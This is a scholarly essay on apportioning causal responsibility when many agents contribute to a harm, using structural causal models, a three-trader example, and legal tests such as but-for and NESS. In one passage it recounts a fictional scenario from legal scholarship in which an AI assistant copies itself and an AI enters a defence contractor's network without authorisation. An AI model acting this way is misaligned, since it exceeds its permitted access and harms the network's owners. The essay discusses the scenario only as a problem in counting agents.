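# Apportioning causal responsibility when many agents contribute to a harm

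## Responsibility, causes and causal models

Apportioning causal responsibility means deciding, when several agents contributed to a harm, which of them caused it, how much each one's act mattered, and how to divide the harm among them. Courts face this task when several defendants have injured one person, and investigators face it after a crash or a collapse. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued over what counts as a cause. Computer scientists joined them more recently, with formal models that let anyone who accepts them calculate the answer. The task gets harder with more agents. Ethicists describe a "problem of many hands", in which so many people and organisations influence a result that tracing it fairly to any one of them becomes very difficult. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) regard the use of AI as an especially bad case of this problem.

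### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show that "responsibility" has several meanings. Deborah Johnson reproduces the story in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard (his role). He was responsible for the loss of the ship because he drank every night (he caused it). Doctors considered him responsible for his actions (he had the mental capacity), and a court held him responsible for the lives and property lost (he was liable). The captain maintained that the winter storms were responsible, which can only be a claim about causes, because a storm cannot be held liable. Vincent, in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, instead distinguishes six concepts and uses them to locate common sources of dispute.

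When many agents contributed to one harm, "who is responsible?" may mean who caused it, how much each act mattered, who is blameworthy, or who must pay. Causation comes first because the other questions mostly presuppose it. Porter and colleagues count an actor as causally responsible if the actor was *a* cause of the event, even if other causes were more important, so causation in this sense has no degrees.

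An act can matter more or less to an outcome. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2018) compares two elections. In the first, a candidate wins 6–5 and would have lost if any one supporter had switched sides. In the second, a candidate wins 11–0 and would still have won if any one supporter had switched. Halpern counts every supporter in both elections as a cause of the victory, but each supporter seems less responsible for it in the second.

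Blame depends on what the agent knew and could control. In Johnson's example, a driver has a heart attack, fails to stop at a stop sign and causes an accident, but she may not be to blame at all. Halpern imagines a doctor whose treatment kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor caused the death, but whether he deserves blame depends on whether he knew, or should have known, of the side effect. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) combines a causal condition with an epistemic one (a condition on the agent's knowledge), but allows that some moral responsibility arises from social norms and expectations without any causing. Porter and colleagues also require control, meaning that the agent could practically have chosen not to cause the event. They add that an agent may be held to account only if it fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. They argue that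 AI systems can never meet these conditions because such systems cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. If a program causes a harm, anyone to blame must be sought among the people and institutions around it.

The law can require someone to pay for a harm that was not their fault. A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm lies within the scope of the duty. But vicarious liability typically makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong, and strict liability can make a company pay for a defective product however careful it was. Johnson describes strict liability as reaching people with no causal connection to the event, whereas Porter and colleagues list causal responsibility among the necessary conditions of liability. Johnson's example is a company that did everything possible to make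 its product safe. Such a company is liable without fault, but it is still causally connected to the harm because it made the product. An employer's vicarious liability would be a better example, although even then the employee must have caused the harm.

The people held liable for a harm may not be its only causes. After an Uber vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver bore criminal liability, although Porter and colleagues point out that there were also well-documented engineering failures. NHS England is worried enough about causal findings turning into blame that it has advised investigators of patient-safety incidents not to use the word "cause" at all. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated, provided everyone remembers that causing a harm is necessary but not sufficient for blame.

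### The cause of one event and the general tendency

Philosophers distinguish actual (or token) causation, which relates particular events, as in "the drought caused the famine", from type causation, which concerns what a kind of event tends to cause, as in "drowsy driving causes crashes". *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives examples showing that either relation can hold without the other. If you reach for your cigarettes, knock over an ink bottle and stain the carpet, your reaching caused the stain, though reaching for cigarettes does not generally cause stains. Drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has died of it because nobody has ever drunk one.

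Apportioning responsibility for a harm requires claims about actual causation. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, notes that these claims depend on what actually happened, that people usually make them afterwards, and that they bear directly on moral and legal responsibility. To establish that one trader's selling caused a particular halt in trading, an analyst has to work out what would have happened that day without it. Evidence that heavy selling tends to disrupt markets would not be enough by itself.

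### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables together with equations that say how each variable's value depends on the others. Halpern introduces the idea with a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not, let MD be 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and let FF be 1 if the forest burns. If either source of fire is enough, the equation for the fire is

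FF = max(L, MD),

so that FF is 1 whenever at least one of L and MD is 1. If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation becomes FF = min(L, MD).

The equality sign here works like an assignment in a computer program. The values of L and MD determine the value of FF, but not vice versa. For example, a fire started by a volcano would not make it true that somebody dropped a match.

A variable is exogenous if its value comes from outside the model, as with the weather and the arsonist's state of mind, and endogenous if an equation in the model determines it. Halpern puts everything exogenous into one variable U with three parts, which determine whether lightning strikes, whether the arsonist drops the match, and whether the fire needs one source or two. A context is a setting of the exogenous variables. In the context (1, 1, 1), lightning strikes, the arsonist drops the match, and either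 alone would start the fire. In (1, 1, 2), both happen and the fire needs both. If no variable influences itself through a loop, the context determines the value of every endogenous variable, and solving the equations in order gives those values.

In an intervention, the analyst replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and solves the remaining equations. To find what would have happened if the arsonist had not dropped the match, the analyst replaces the equation for MD with MD = 0. In the context (1, 1, 1), L is still 1, so FF = max(1, 0) = 1 and the forest burns anyway. In the context (1, 1, 2), FF = min(1, 0) = 0 and there is no fire. Each result is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different.

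Striking out a variable's equation, rather than just changing its value, stops the change from spreading back to the variable's causes. Hitchcock models a girl, Suzy, throwing a stone at a window, with separate equations for whether the stone flies, whether it hits the window and whether the window breaks. If an intervention sets "the stone hits" to 0, the window stays whole, but Suzy still threw the stone and it still flew. The procedure assumes that one equation can be removed without changing the others. Philosophers call this property modularity, and not all accept it as a general requirement.

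Halpern argues that using a causal model to define causes is not circular, because the equations express only the effects of interventions, on which people generally agree, and leave open which event actually caused the outcome. Hitchcock similarly points out that inspecting a model is not enough to identify causes, because that also requires a definition of "cause". Which events count as causes also depends on the variables the modeller includes. If a model has no variable for smoking, no analysis of it will conclude that smoking caused Sam's lung cancer. Halpern welcomes this dependence because he thinks disagreements about causes should be argued as disagreements about which model better describes the world, while Hitchcock treats it as a recurring difficulty.

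### The but-for test, overdetermination and preemption

Under the simplest definition, the but-for test, an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. Courts use this test widely. David Hume stated the idea behind it as early as 1748, and the philosopher David Lewis built his theory of causation on it in 1973. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens its main discussion with a passage in which Lewis wrote, "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference". The test takes one intervention in a structural causal model. We remove the act and run the equations to see whether the harm still occurs.

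It has been clear since at least 1925 that the but-for test misses some causes. In one of Hitchcock's examples, Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a window, the stones hit it at the same instant, and it breaks. Either stone would have broken the window without the other, so by the but-for test neither throw caused the damage. This is overdetermination, in which more causes are present than the outcome needs, so removing one does not change the outcome. Hitchcock reports that most people would call both throws causes. Lewis was less sure that such cases elicit any clear judgement, and he declined to test his theory on them.

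In another story, Billy is ready to throw his stone but lets Suzy go first. She throws and the window breaks. If she hadn't thrown, Billy would have, and the window would still have broken. Suzy's throw therefore also fails the but-for test, although hers was the only stone thrown. This is called preemption, where one cause produces the outcome and a backup would have produced it otherwise. If ST stands for Suzy's throw and BT for Billy's, the equation for the backup is BT = 1 − ST, so setting ST to 0 makes Billy throw. Nearly everyone who considers such cases names the preempting act as a cause, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a cause need not be necessary for its effect. Lawyers and philosophers have therefore devised other tests, including tests of whether an act was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm.

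### Three traders and a trading halt

We can compare the methods using a small numerical example. Trading agents A, B and C can sell at most 2, 1 and 1 units of an asset. Trading halts if together they sell at least 3 units, and the halt is the harm. All three sell their maximum.

Write a, b and c for the number of units that each agent sells, and let H be 1 if trading halts and 0 if it does not. The equation is

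H = 1 if a + b + c ≥ 3, and H = 0 otherwise.

The causes of each agent's sales are exogenous, and the context sets a = 2, b = 1 and c = 1. The total is 4, one more than is needed to trigger the halt, so H = 1. Removing an agent means setting its sales to zero by intervention while leaving the other agents' sales unchanged.

| Agents removed | Units sold | Does trading halt? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | Yes |
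| A | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | No |
| B | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 | Yes |
| C | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | Yes |
| B and C | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | No |

A's sale is a but-for cause because removing it prevents the halt. Removing B alone does not prevent the halt, because C's unit still brings the total to 3, and the same is true of removing C alone. B and C are like the two stone-throwers whose stones hit together, because given A's two units, either B's or C's unit was enough to cause the halt, and both were present.

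A is not responsible for the whole harm, because its two units would not have caused the halt by themselves. At least one more unit was needed, and B and C supplied it. Removing both of them would prevent the halt, as removing A would. But-for verdicts also cannot be read as shares of responsibility, because they need not add up to one harm. If the threshold were 4 units, removing any one of the three agents would prevent the halt, so each would be a but-for cause with an equal claim to the whole harm. If the threshold were 2, there would be no but-for causes, because removing any one agent would still leave at least 2 units sold.

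Several divisions seem reasonable at first. Dividing by units sold assigns half to A and a quarter each to B and C. Dividing equally among everyone who sold assigns a third to each. Assigning responsibility only to but-for causes gives A all of it. All three divisions are consistent with the equation for H and with every row of the table, so choosing between them requires a further principle about what a share is meant to measure.

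## Choosing the agents, the outcome and the alternatives

We described the harm as a trading halt, counted three agents, and compared each agent's selling with selling nothing. With those choices, we found that A was the only but-for cause of the halt. Another analyst could reasonably choose differently and reach a different verdict from the same trading records.

### How finely to describe the outcome

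Suppose the exchange halts trading for ten minutes if the agents sell 3 units, and for an hour if they sell 4. The agents sold 4, so trading stopped for an hour. A is still the only but-for cause if the harm is described as "a halt". If it is described as "an hour-long halt", all three agents are but-for causes, because removing B or C would shorten the halt to ten minutes. An investor who lost money only after the tenth minute has good reason to prefer the more specific description.

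Some descriptions are too coarse to model. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, imagine a careless camper who will go camping in June unless the forest burns in May, and who will start a fire if he goes. With a single variable for "the forest burns", he goes exactly when there is no fire, and there is a fire exactly when he goes, so the equations have no solution. Using separate variables for a fire in May and a fire in June solves the problem.

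### Who counts as one agent

Now suppose A runs as two agents, A1 and A2, which sell 1 unit each. B and C still sell 1 unit each, so the total remains 4.

| Agents removed | Units sold | Does trading halt? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Yes |
| Any one | 3 | Yes |
| Any two | 2 | No |

No single agent passes the but-for test any more, although the sales haven't changed. Merging agents can have the opposite effect. If we count B and C in the original case as one agent selling 2 units, that agent becomes a but-for cause alongside A, because A's 2 units are not enough by themselves.

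Anyone who expects to be judged by the but-for test therefore has a reason to split their agents up. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect people to hide responsibility this way, much as companies do with subsidiaries of subsidiaries, and note that starting another copy of an AI model is far easier than creating a corporate identity. In their fictional example, a household's AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and at some point an AI gets into a defence contractor's network without authorisation. The assistant and its copies could be counted as one agent or as eighteen.

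Arbel and colleagues think the law needs to identify AI agents in two ways. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human principal, so that a court can ask whether that person was at fault. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agents themselves as lasting units with coherent goals, so that penalties can influence what they do. If A1 and A2 have the same operator, thin identity groups them together, but thick identity might not, because copies of one model can have competing goals. Agents built on different models can also share a goal. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, run by AIs and owned by humans, whose managers would have an incentive to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Even if that worked, it would not help anyone count the agents in a harm that has already happened.

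I think how we group agents should depend on what the finding is for. Copies run by one operator should count as one agent when the question is who should pay, because otherwise the operator could avoid paying by starting more copies. An engineer looking for a fault should treat the copies separately, because one may have malfunctioned while the others worked properly.

A model can also include both levels. Let P be 1 if A's operator starts the two copies and 0 if not, and let each copy sell P units. Setting P to 0 removes both copies' sales, 2 units in total, and prevents the halt, so the operator's decision is a but-for cause even though neither copy's sale is one.

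This seems right for software, but the same structure is troubling when the subordinates are people. In their review of Halpern's book *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour describe a gang leader who orders his obedient gang to join him in a murder. They all shoot at once, and any one shot would have killed the victim. Nobody would have fired without the leader, but the victim would still have died if any one follower had not fired. The leader is therefore the only but-for cause, and also the only cause under Halpern's preferred definition. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result "morally intolerable".

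### Whether silence counts

Return to the original three traders and add a monitor, M, which could have stopped the sales and stayed silent. Let m be 1 if M stops the sales and 0 if it stays silent. The equation becomes

H = 1 if m = 0 and a + b + c ≥ 3, and H = 0 otherwise.

Setting m to 1 prevents the halt, so M's silence and A's selling are both but-for causes of the halt. If the analyst leaves M out of the model, M cannot count as a cause.

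If omissions count as causes, it is hard to know where to stop. The exchange's staff could have unplugged a server, but so could a passing electrician. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a hospital with 100 doctors, where Billy stays ill because nobody gives him his medicine. Only one doctor had the job of treating him, but any of the other 99 could have done it, so by the but-for test all 100 omissions caused him to stay ill. To exclude the 99, Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of situations by how normal they are, which treats it as normal for a doctor to treat her own patients but not someone else's.

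"Normal" can mean several things, including what usually happens, what morality or an institution's rules require, and how a device is supposed to work. These meanings can conflict. If M was installed to stop dangerous selling but failed to respond to every previous warning, its silence was statistically normal but also a failure to function as intended. When assigning responsibility, I would judge M by its intended function, because otherwise a monitor that failed often enough could stop counting as a cause.

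### What each agent would have done instead

If A had sold only 1 unit, the total would have been 3 and trading would still have halted. A's selling is therefore a but-for cause of the halt compared with selling nothing, but not compared with selling 1 unit. Suppose a rule had limited each agent to 1 unit. A would have broken the rule, but the breach would not have been a but-for cause of the halt, because trading would have halted even if A had complied.

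Rules and standards often provide the baseline action. In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a car's seat belt breaks in a crash and the passenger dies. The belt could count as a cause of the death if it was weaker than the law required, but if it met the standard and broke under extreme force, people would blame the circumstances of the crash.

Someone else might also have taken the agent's place. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, considers the 2000 US presidential election, which Al Gore lost to George W. Bush while Ralph Nader ran as a third-party candidate. If Nader had not run, there would probably have been no other strong third-party candidate, and most of his votes would have gone to Gore. If Gore had not run, the Democrats would have nominated someone else, who would have taken most of Gore's votes. So Nader's entry was a cause of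 Gore's defeat, but Gore's entry was not a cause of Nader's defeat. By the same reasoning, if A's client would have hired another trader to sell the same 2 units, A's selling was not a but-for cause of the halt. I am reluctant to use this baseline to assign responsibility, because a hired killer could also argue that the client would have hired someone else.

The range of alternatives can affect which acts count as causes, even if nobody would have chosen them. Halpern discusses a vote in which 17 people choose one candidate, 2 choose a second, and nobody chooses a third. Under the definition of causation he developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, an act can be a cause if it would have made a difference after some suitable change to what others did. Suppose 8 of the winner's supporters had chosen the third candidate, making the count 9–2–8. If one of the runner-up's supporters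 had then also switched to the third candidate, the leaders would have tied at 9. The two votes against the winner therefore count as causes of the victory, but they would not if the third candidate had not been an option.

### Which intermediate steps to include

Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone gets there first. If the model contains only the two throws and whether the bottle breaks, the throws play identical roles, so no definition can count Suzy's throw as a cause without also counting Billy's. Halpern and Hitchcock add variables for whether each stone hits the intact bottle, and then only Suzy's throw is a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition. They conclude that a model of such a case needs a variable whose value depends on which of the two rival causes operated. In a shooting, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered.

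B and C also have identical roles in the equation for H. If the exchange's records showed that A's and B's units had already brought the total to 3 when C's unit sold, the analyst could add a variable for the sale that triggered the halt, and so treat B like Suzy and C like Billy. Without such records, the analyst would have no justification for treating B and C differently.

An analyst must sometimes choose between intermediate variables that fit the same facts. Halpern takes an example from the philosopher Clark Glymour and colleagues in which five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two people agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first disagrees with them, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so the group goes.

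In a model with only the votes and the result, all five votes are causes of going, including the three against. If Halpern adds variables for which part of the rule applied, only the first two votes are causes. But he can restate the rule as two different conditions that give the same result for every possible set of votes. With variables for those conditions, all five votes are causes again. An analyst therefore cannot tell which votes mattered by counting them, and has to find out how the ranch actually reached its decision.

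### Defending a model

Halpern thinks disputes about causes should be argued as disputes about models, but he does not think there has to be a single right model. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example of a traffic accident, an engineer might blame the design of the road, while a sociologist might blame the pub where the driver got drunk. Both could be right, and a causal model can represent either answer. Once the modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct. The choice of variables is partly subjective, but the modeller has to be able to defend it.

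They offer some criteria for doing so:

- **Enough variables.** The model should be able to represent the difference between the rival accounts of what happened.
- **Enough values.** If a stuck door opens only when someone pushes it hard, a variable for "a hard push or not" is sufficient. If any push at all sets off a burglar alarm, the variable also needs a value for a gentle push. Likewise, a model in which A can sell only 0 or 2 units cannot be used to ask what would have happened if A had sold 1.
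- **Independent variables.** "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" should not be separate variables, because no intervention could make her say it loudly without saying it.
- **Exclusive values.** Two values of one variable should never be able to hold together. A variable that is 1 if Suzy's stone hits and 0 if Billy's does has no way to represent both stones hitting.

A model that breaks these rules can give wrong or meaningless answers about interventions, so critics can appeal to more than intuition. But more than one model will usually satisfy the rules. In *Causes and Explanations* (2005), where they presented their definition, Halpern and Pearl accept that the choice is ultimately subjective and depends partly on what the model is for. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) define causation relative to a chosen language. One event causes another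 if it is a but-for cause when some true statement in that language is held fixed.

The obvious objection is that modellers can get whatever verdict they want. A ranking of normality makes this worse, and Halpern and Hitchcock admit that a modeller could use one to deny any causal claim. Rosenberg and Glymour accuse Halpern of something similar, summarising his argument as "I need it to be the case that p; therefore, p". He notices that ranking a certain situation as abnormal would stop Suzy's throw from being a cause by itself, and then says that the situation doesn't seem so abnormal after all.

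I think the objection is right about rankings chosen after the modeller has seen the verdict. It is weaker when the ranking comes from something written before the harm, such as M's instructions or a limit on sales.

### Whether verdicts settle as the model grows

An analyst can always add another variable to a model, and doing so may change the verdict. Halpern and Hitchcock suggested that if the verdicts eventually stop changing, the model at which they settle is probably detailed enough, but that if the verdicts keep changing, a lawyer could fairly object to stopping at any particular model.

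Halpern later proved that whether one event counts as a cause of another can keep changing indefinitely as variables are added, even if the additions are all "conservative extensions", which leave the relations among the old variables unchanged. For example, a model might contain two events, E and F, that both happen and have no effect on each other. The modeller adds a variable X that is actually 1, and F would not have happened if E and X had both been 0. E now counts as a cause of F under Halpern and Pearl's definition, because F depends on E when X is set to 0. Adding another variable can cancel the effect of X, so that E is no longer a cause. The modeller can repeat these two steps as often as they like.

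Halpern does not find this very worrying, because each switch back to "cause" relies on a new variable taking an abnormal value. If the ranking of normality rules such values out, adding variables can still stop a single event from being a cause, but cannot make it a cause again. (A combination of events can become a cause once, and then stop being one.) He concedes that ruling them out is a strong assumption, but defends it by arguing that the variables people leave out usually have their expected values. That is less reassuring after an accident, when investigators may be looking for a variable that did not have its expected value.

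But-for verdicts are more stable. Halpern shows that a conservative extension preserves every counterfactual about the old variables, including but-for verdicts. Such an extension can therefore add but-for causes but cannot remove any. Adding the silent monitor to the trading case is a conservative extension, so A is still a but-for cause and M becomes one too. The verdict on A changed when we split A because we then asked about each of its 2 units separately instead of both together.

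### What to disclose and vary

An analyst should state how they described the outcome, how they grouped the agents, which omissions they considered and why, what they assumed each agent would have done instead, and what evidence supports any intermediate variables. Someone who rejects the verdict can then point to the choice they disagree with. It's best to make these choices before calculating anything, and to explain any later changes.

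The analyst should then repeat the calculation with each alternative that someone involved could reasonably defend, separately and in combination. For example, if A runs as two agents and the model includes the silent monitor, removing any one seller still leaves 3 units, so M, which sold nothing, is the only but-for cause of the halt.

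## Testing for causation in law: but-for, NESS and their rivals

To decide whether a defendant caused a harm, a court asks two questions. The first, factual causation, is whether the defendant's act contributed to the harm. The second, scope of liability (the older term is "proximate cause"), is whether the connection is close enough to hold the defendant liable.

*Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress, 2001) illustrates the difference between factually causing an injury and being liable for it with the example of someone who recklessly throws a stone. The stone hits a bird, which falls unconscious into a smokestack, catches fire, flies out and drops dead into a fireworks factory. The explosion shakes a flowerpot off a windowsill ten blocks away, and the pot lands on somebody's head. The throw was a factual cause of the head injury, but the thrower would escape liability under a rule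 that covers only foreseeable injuries.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, part of a series that summarises American law for judges, treats factual causation and scope of liability in separate chapters. The first two Restatements put both under the heading of "legal cause", a term that never became widely used in the courts. Fumerton and Kress accept that policy decides the scope of liability, but they think factual causation might involve no value judgements. But-for, NESS and their rivals are all tests of factual causation.

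### The but-for test in court

Courts start with the but-for test, which the American Law Institute adopts in section 26 of the Restatement. The test requires only that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act. Other conditions may also have been necessary, whether innocent or wrongful, known or unknown, so it is no defence for A that B and C also sold.

Scalia (2014), writing for the US Supreme Court in *Burrage v. United States*, applied the but-for test to a death from several drugs. Joshua Banka died after smoking marijuana, injecting oxycodone, and then injecting heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years if a death "results from" the use of the drug that the defendant sold. A toxicologist and a medical examiner testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived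 without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and Burrage was sentenced to 20 years.

The Supreme Court reversed the judgment 9–0. Scalia gave "results from" its ordinary meaning, which he took to be but-for causation. Everyone would agree that a baseball team's 1–0 win resulted from its home run in the first inning, but nobody would say that of a 5–2 win. The contribution need not be large, though. Poison given to a man already weak from several diseases is a cause of his death if he would have survived without it.

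The government replied that drug users often mix drugs and that at least 46 percent of overdose deaths in 2010 involved more than one. It wanted the court to count any drug that contributed to a combination, so long as the combination was a but-for cause of death. Scalia objected that the government could not say how large a contribution had to be. Congress could have written "contributes to" in the statute, and courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

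If a similar law punished a trader whenever a halt "results from" that trader's selling, A would be guilty and B and C would not. Scalia left open whether to make an exception for an act that would have been enough by itself, as when one attacker stabs a victim while another shoots him and either wound would have killed him. That exception would not cover B or C, because each sold only one unit, which could not have halted trading alone.

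The test also requires evidence about something that did not happen. One of the experts in *Burrage* could say only that the death would have been "very less likely" without the heroin. In civil cases about toxic substances, claimants often rely on studies of groups, which can show a substance's general effects but not whose illness it caused. The American Law Institute reports that courts have generally let such a case go to a jury if exposure more than doubles the rate of the disease. More than half of the illnesses among exposed people would then probably not have occurred without the exposure, so the exposure more likely than not caused any given one. Toulson (2016), in *Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board*, advised caution with this reasoning because a tiny risk is still very small after it doubles.

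### Two fires

Two people independently start fires that merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so the harm is overdetermined and neither fire passes the but-for test. If courts applied only that test, each fire-starter could escape liability by pointing to the other's fire, and the owner would get no compensation.

Hart and Tony Honoré discussed this case in their book *Causation in the Law*, and American courts decided real versions of it in the 1920s. The UK Supreme Court considered it in *FCA v Arch* (2021), along with a case of two hunters who shoot a hiker at the same moment, each with a bullet that would have killed him instantly. The judges thought it plainly contrary to common sense to say that neither hunter caused the death. They also thought that the but-for test is far more often too generous than too strict. For example, if a ship sinks with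 its cargo, the cargo would not have been lost but for the decision to build the ship. The rules on scope of liability are meant to exclude causes like that.

If only one bullet had hit the hiker and nobody could tell who fired it, the problem would be one of evidence. Under section 28 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, if a claimant sues everyone who exposed him to the risk and proves that at least one of them caused the harm, each defendant must prove that it was someone else. This rule does not help with the two fires, because everyone already knows what happened.

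Some lawyers think the but-for test gives the right answer even here. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility*, Justice Edelman doubts that anyone would call one event the cause of another if it made no difference to whether the other occurred. A court that agreed with him could still hold both fire-starters liable, but it would need a reason other than causation. Most alternatives to the but-for test are meant to keep causation as the basis for liability.

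### Substantial factor

The first two Restatements let courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in producing the harm. Each of the two fires obviously was, but the phrase gives courts no method for deciding harder cases, and Scalia cites two American decisions that interpret the idea in conflicting ways.

In an 1893 Texas case, the court treated an act as a cause if it "contributed materially" to the result, even if other acts would have produced that result anyway. By that test, B is a cause of the trading halt, at least if one unit in four is material. In a 1991 Arkansas case, the court refused to find causation where the other causes were clearly sufficient and the defendant's act was clearly insufficient. A and C sold 3 units between them and B sold only 1, so by that test B is not a cause, and neither is C.

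The substantial factor test also spread beyond the problem it was meant for. The Petrie-Flom Center notes that people have confused its use in the two-fires problem with its use in toxic exposure cases, where claimants argue that one company's product was a substantial factor in their illness. The American Law Institute dropped the test from the third Restatement. Garmisa (2021) reports that the Institute's reasons persuaded Massachusetts's highest court to use the but-for test in most cases, including most of those with several alleged causes.

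A well-known American torts textbook, which Scalia quotes, proposes a more precise rule. If several people's combined conduct is a but-for cause of an event, but the but-for test would absolve each of them individually, then each person's conduct is a cause. B and C fit this description, because removing both prevents the halt but removing either one alone does not. However, the group made up of B, C and a passer-by who was buying a coffee at the time also fits, because their combined conduct is a but-for cause and the test absolves each of them individually. The rule also requires that the conduct be "so related" to the event, which presumably excludes buying the coffee, but that phrase assumes an answer to the question of what counts as a cause. According to the textbook, no judge had approved the rule as of 1984.

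### Material contribution

British courts have a similar idea called material contribution. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker caught a lung disease from breathing silica dust. Most of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, for which his employers were not at fault. The rest came from swing grinders, where they had broken a statutory duty to intercept it. The House of Lords held that all the dust together had caused the disease, so the worker had to prove only that the grinders contributed more than a negligible amount. It rejected the approach of one of the Scottish judges, who had asked which source was the more probable cause and chosen the hammers.

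In *Williams*, Toulson applied the same reasoning to a delay. Williams arrived at a hospital in Bermuda at 11.17 with appendicitis. His appendix began to rupture at about 15.19, and surgeons operated at about 21.30, at least two hours and twenty minutes later than they should have. By then the infection had injured his heart and lungs. The trial judge found that prompt treatment might have prevented these injuries, but was not satisfied that it probably would have, and awarded only $2,000 for the extra hours of pain. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Bermuda, held the hospital liable for the injuries because the infection had built up in one continuous process and the negligent delay had added to it. Williams kept a revised award of $60,000.

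A defendant does not materially contribute to a harm merely by adding another possible cause. In a 1988 case, doctors negligently gave a premature baby too much oxygen, and he developed an eye condition. Too much oxygen can cause the condition, but so can several other problems that premature babies have. The claim failed because nothing showed that the oxygen had played any part.

The units in the trading case are more like the dust, because they all went into one total and that total caused the halt. So A, B and C all contributed, unless one unit is negligible.

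It is less clear how this relates to the but-for test. Toulson discusses a patient who was too weak to clear her own vomit and suffered brain damage. Negligent treatment had caused part of her weakness, and an illness that was nobody's fault had caused the rest. He says that her case satisfied the but-for test because her total weakness caused the harm. But even if she would have escaped harm without any of the weakness, she might still have been harmed without the part caused by negligence. The government reasoned the same way in *Burrage*, from the combination of drugs to the heroin, and Scalia rejected the argument.

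Scalia was interpreting a criminal statute, while Toulson was deciding a claim for compensation. But *Causation in homicide* (2024) cites English criminal cases that also endorse material contribution. In one, about a death from careless driving, Toulson himself said that the jury must ultimately decide whether the defendant should "fairly be regarded" as having brought about the death, so an English jury might well have convicted Burrage.

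### Section 27

The American Law Institute keeps the but-for test and adds an exception for cases like the two fires. Under section 27, reproduced in Open Casebook, each of several acts counts as a factual cause if it would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time without the others. Each fire meets this condition, so both count. Sebok's *Damages* explains that under this rule a second sufficient cause does not stop a wrongful act from being a cause.

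The wording of section 27 does not settle which of the traders' sales belong on the list of "multiple acts". A's sale is already a but-for cause. If we take A's 2 units as given and list only B's and C's sales, each would have been a but-for cause without the other, so both count as causes. If we list all three sales, we have to test B's without either A's or C's, and B's single unit would not have caused a halt.

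### The NESS test

NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Hart and Honoré developed the underlying idea, and the legal scholar Richard Wright turned it into a test in articles published from 1985. Fumerton and Kress criticise the test but call it the most successful and influential work in the area. Wright wanted a purely factual test of causation, so that courts could argue separately about who should pay.

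An act is a cause under NESS if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. To apply the test:

1. List the relevant conditions that were actually present.
2. Choose a set of them that was sufficient for the harm.
3. Take the act out of the set. If the remaining conditions are no longer sufficient, the act is a cause.
4. If they are still sufficient, try another set. The act fails the test only if no set works.

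In the trading case, the sets look like this:

| Sales in the set | Units | Sufficient for the halt? | Sales the set needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 4 | Yes | A |
| A and B | 3 | Yes | A and B |
| A and C | 3 | Yes | A and C |
| B and C | 2 | No | None |
| Any one alone | 1 or 2 | No | None |

A, B and C all pass the NESS test. The first row corresponds to the but-for test, which considers only the full set of sales and so identifies only A as a cause. NESS also lets us consider A's and B's sales without C's. Both were necessary to make up the 3 units, and together they were sufficient whether or not C sold, so we don't have to imagine that C never sold.

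The coffee drinker fails the NESS test because removing his coffee from a set never changes whether the set is sufficient. This makes NESS better than the textbook's rule about groups. Unlike section 27, NESS also doesn't require us to decide in advance which acts to list, because we can try every set.

NESS also makes it harder to escape a finding of causation by splitting up an agent. If A runs as two copies that sell 1 unit each, neither copy is a but-for cause, but both pass NESS, because any three of the four single-unit sales are sufficient and each of the three is necessary. But the way A's sales are grouped can still affect whether the other traders count as causes. If A had sold 3 units, its sale would have been sufficient by itself, and no sufficient set would have needed B or C. If A had sold the same 3 units through three copies, B would be a cause again, because two of the copies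 and B add up to 3.

### Is "sufficient" circular?

Fumerton and Kress object that Wright has not made clear what "sufficient" means. On one interpretation, a set of conditions is sufficient if the laws of nature guarantee the harm whenever those conditions are present. This assumes that the world is deterministic. If a process involves real chance, there may be no set of conditions that guarantees the result, and then nothing would count as a cause under NESS.

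This interpretation also has trouble with preemption, as when Suzy's stone breaks the bottle just before Billy's arrives. Billy's throw, his good aim and the clear path in front of him together guarantee that the bottle will be broken by the time his stone gets there, because his stone will break it if nothing else already has. Without his throw, the other two conditions do not guarantee this. So Billy's throw passes the test, even though Suzy's stone broke the bottle.

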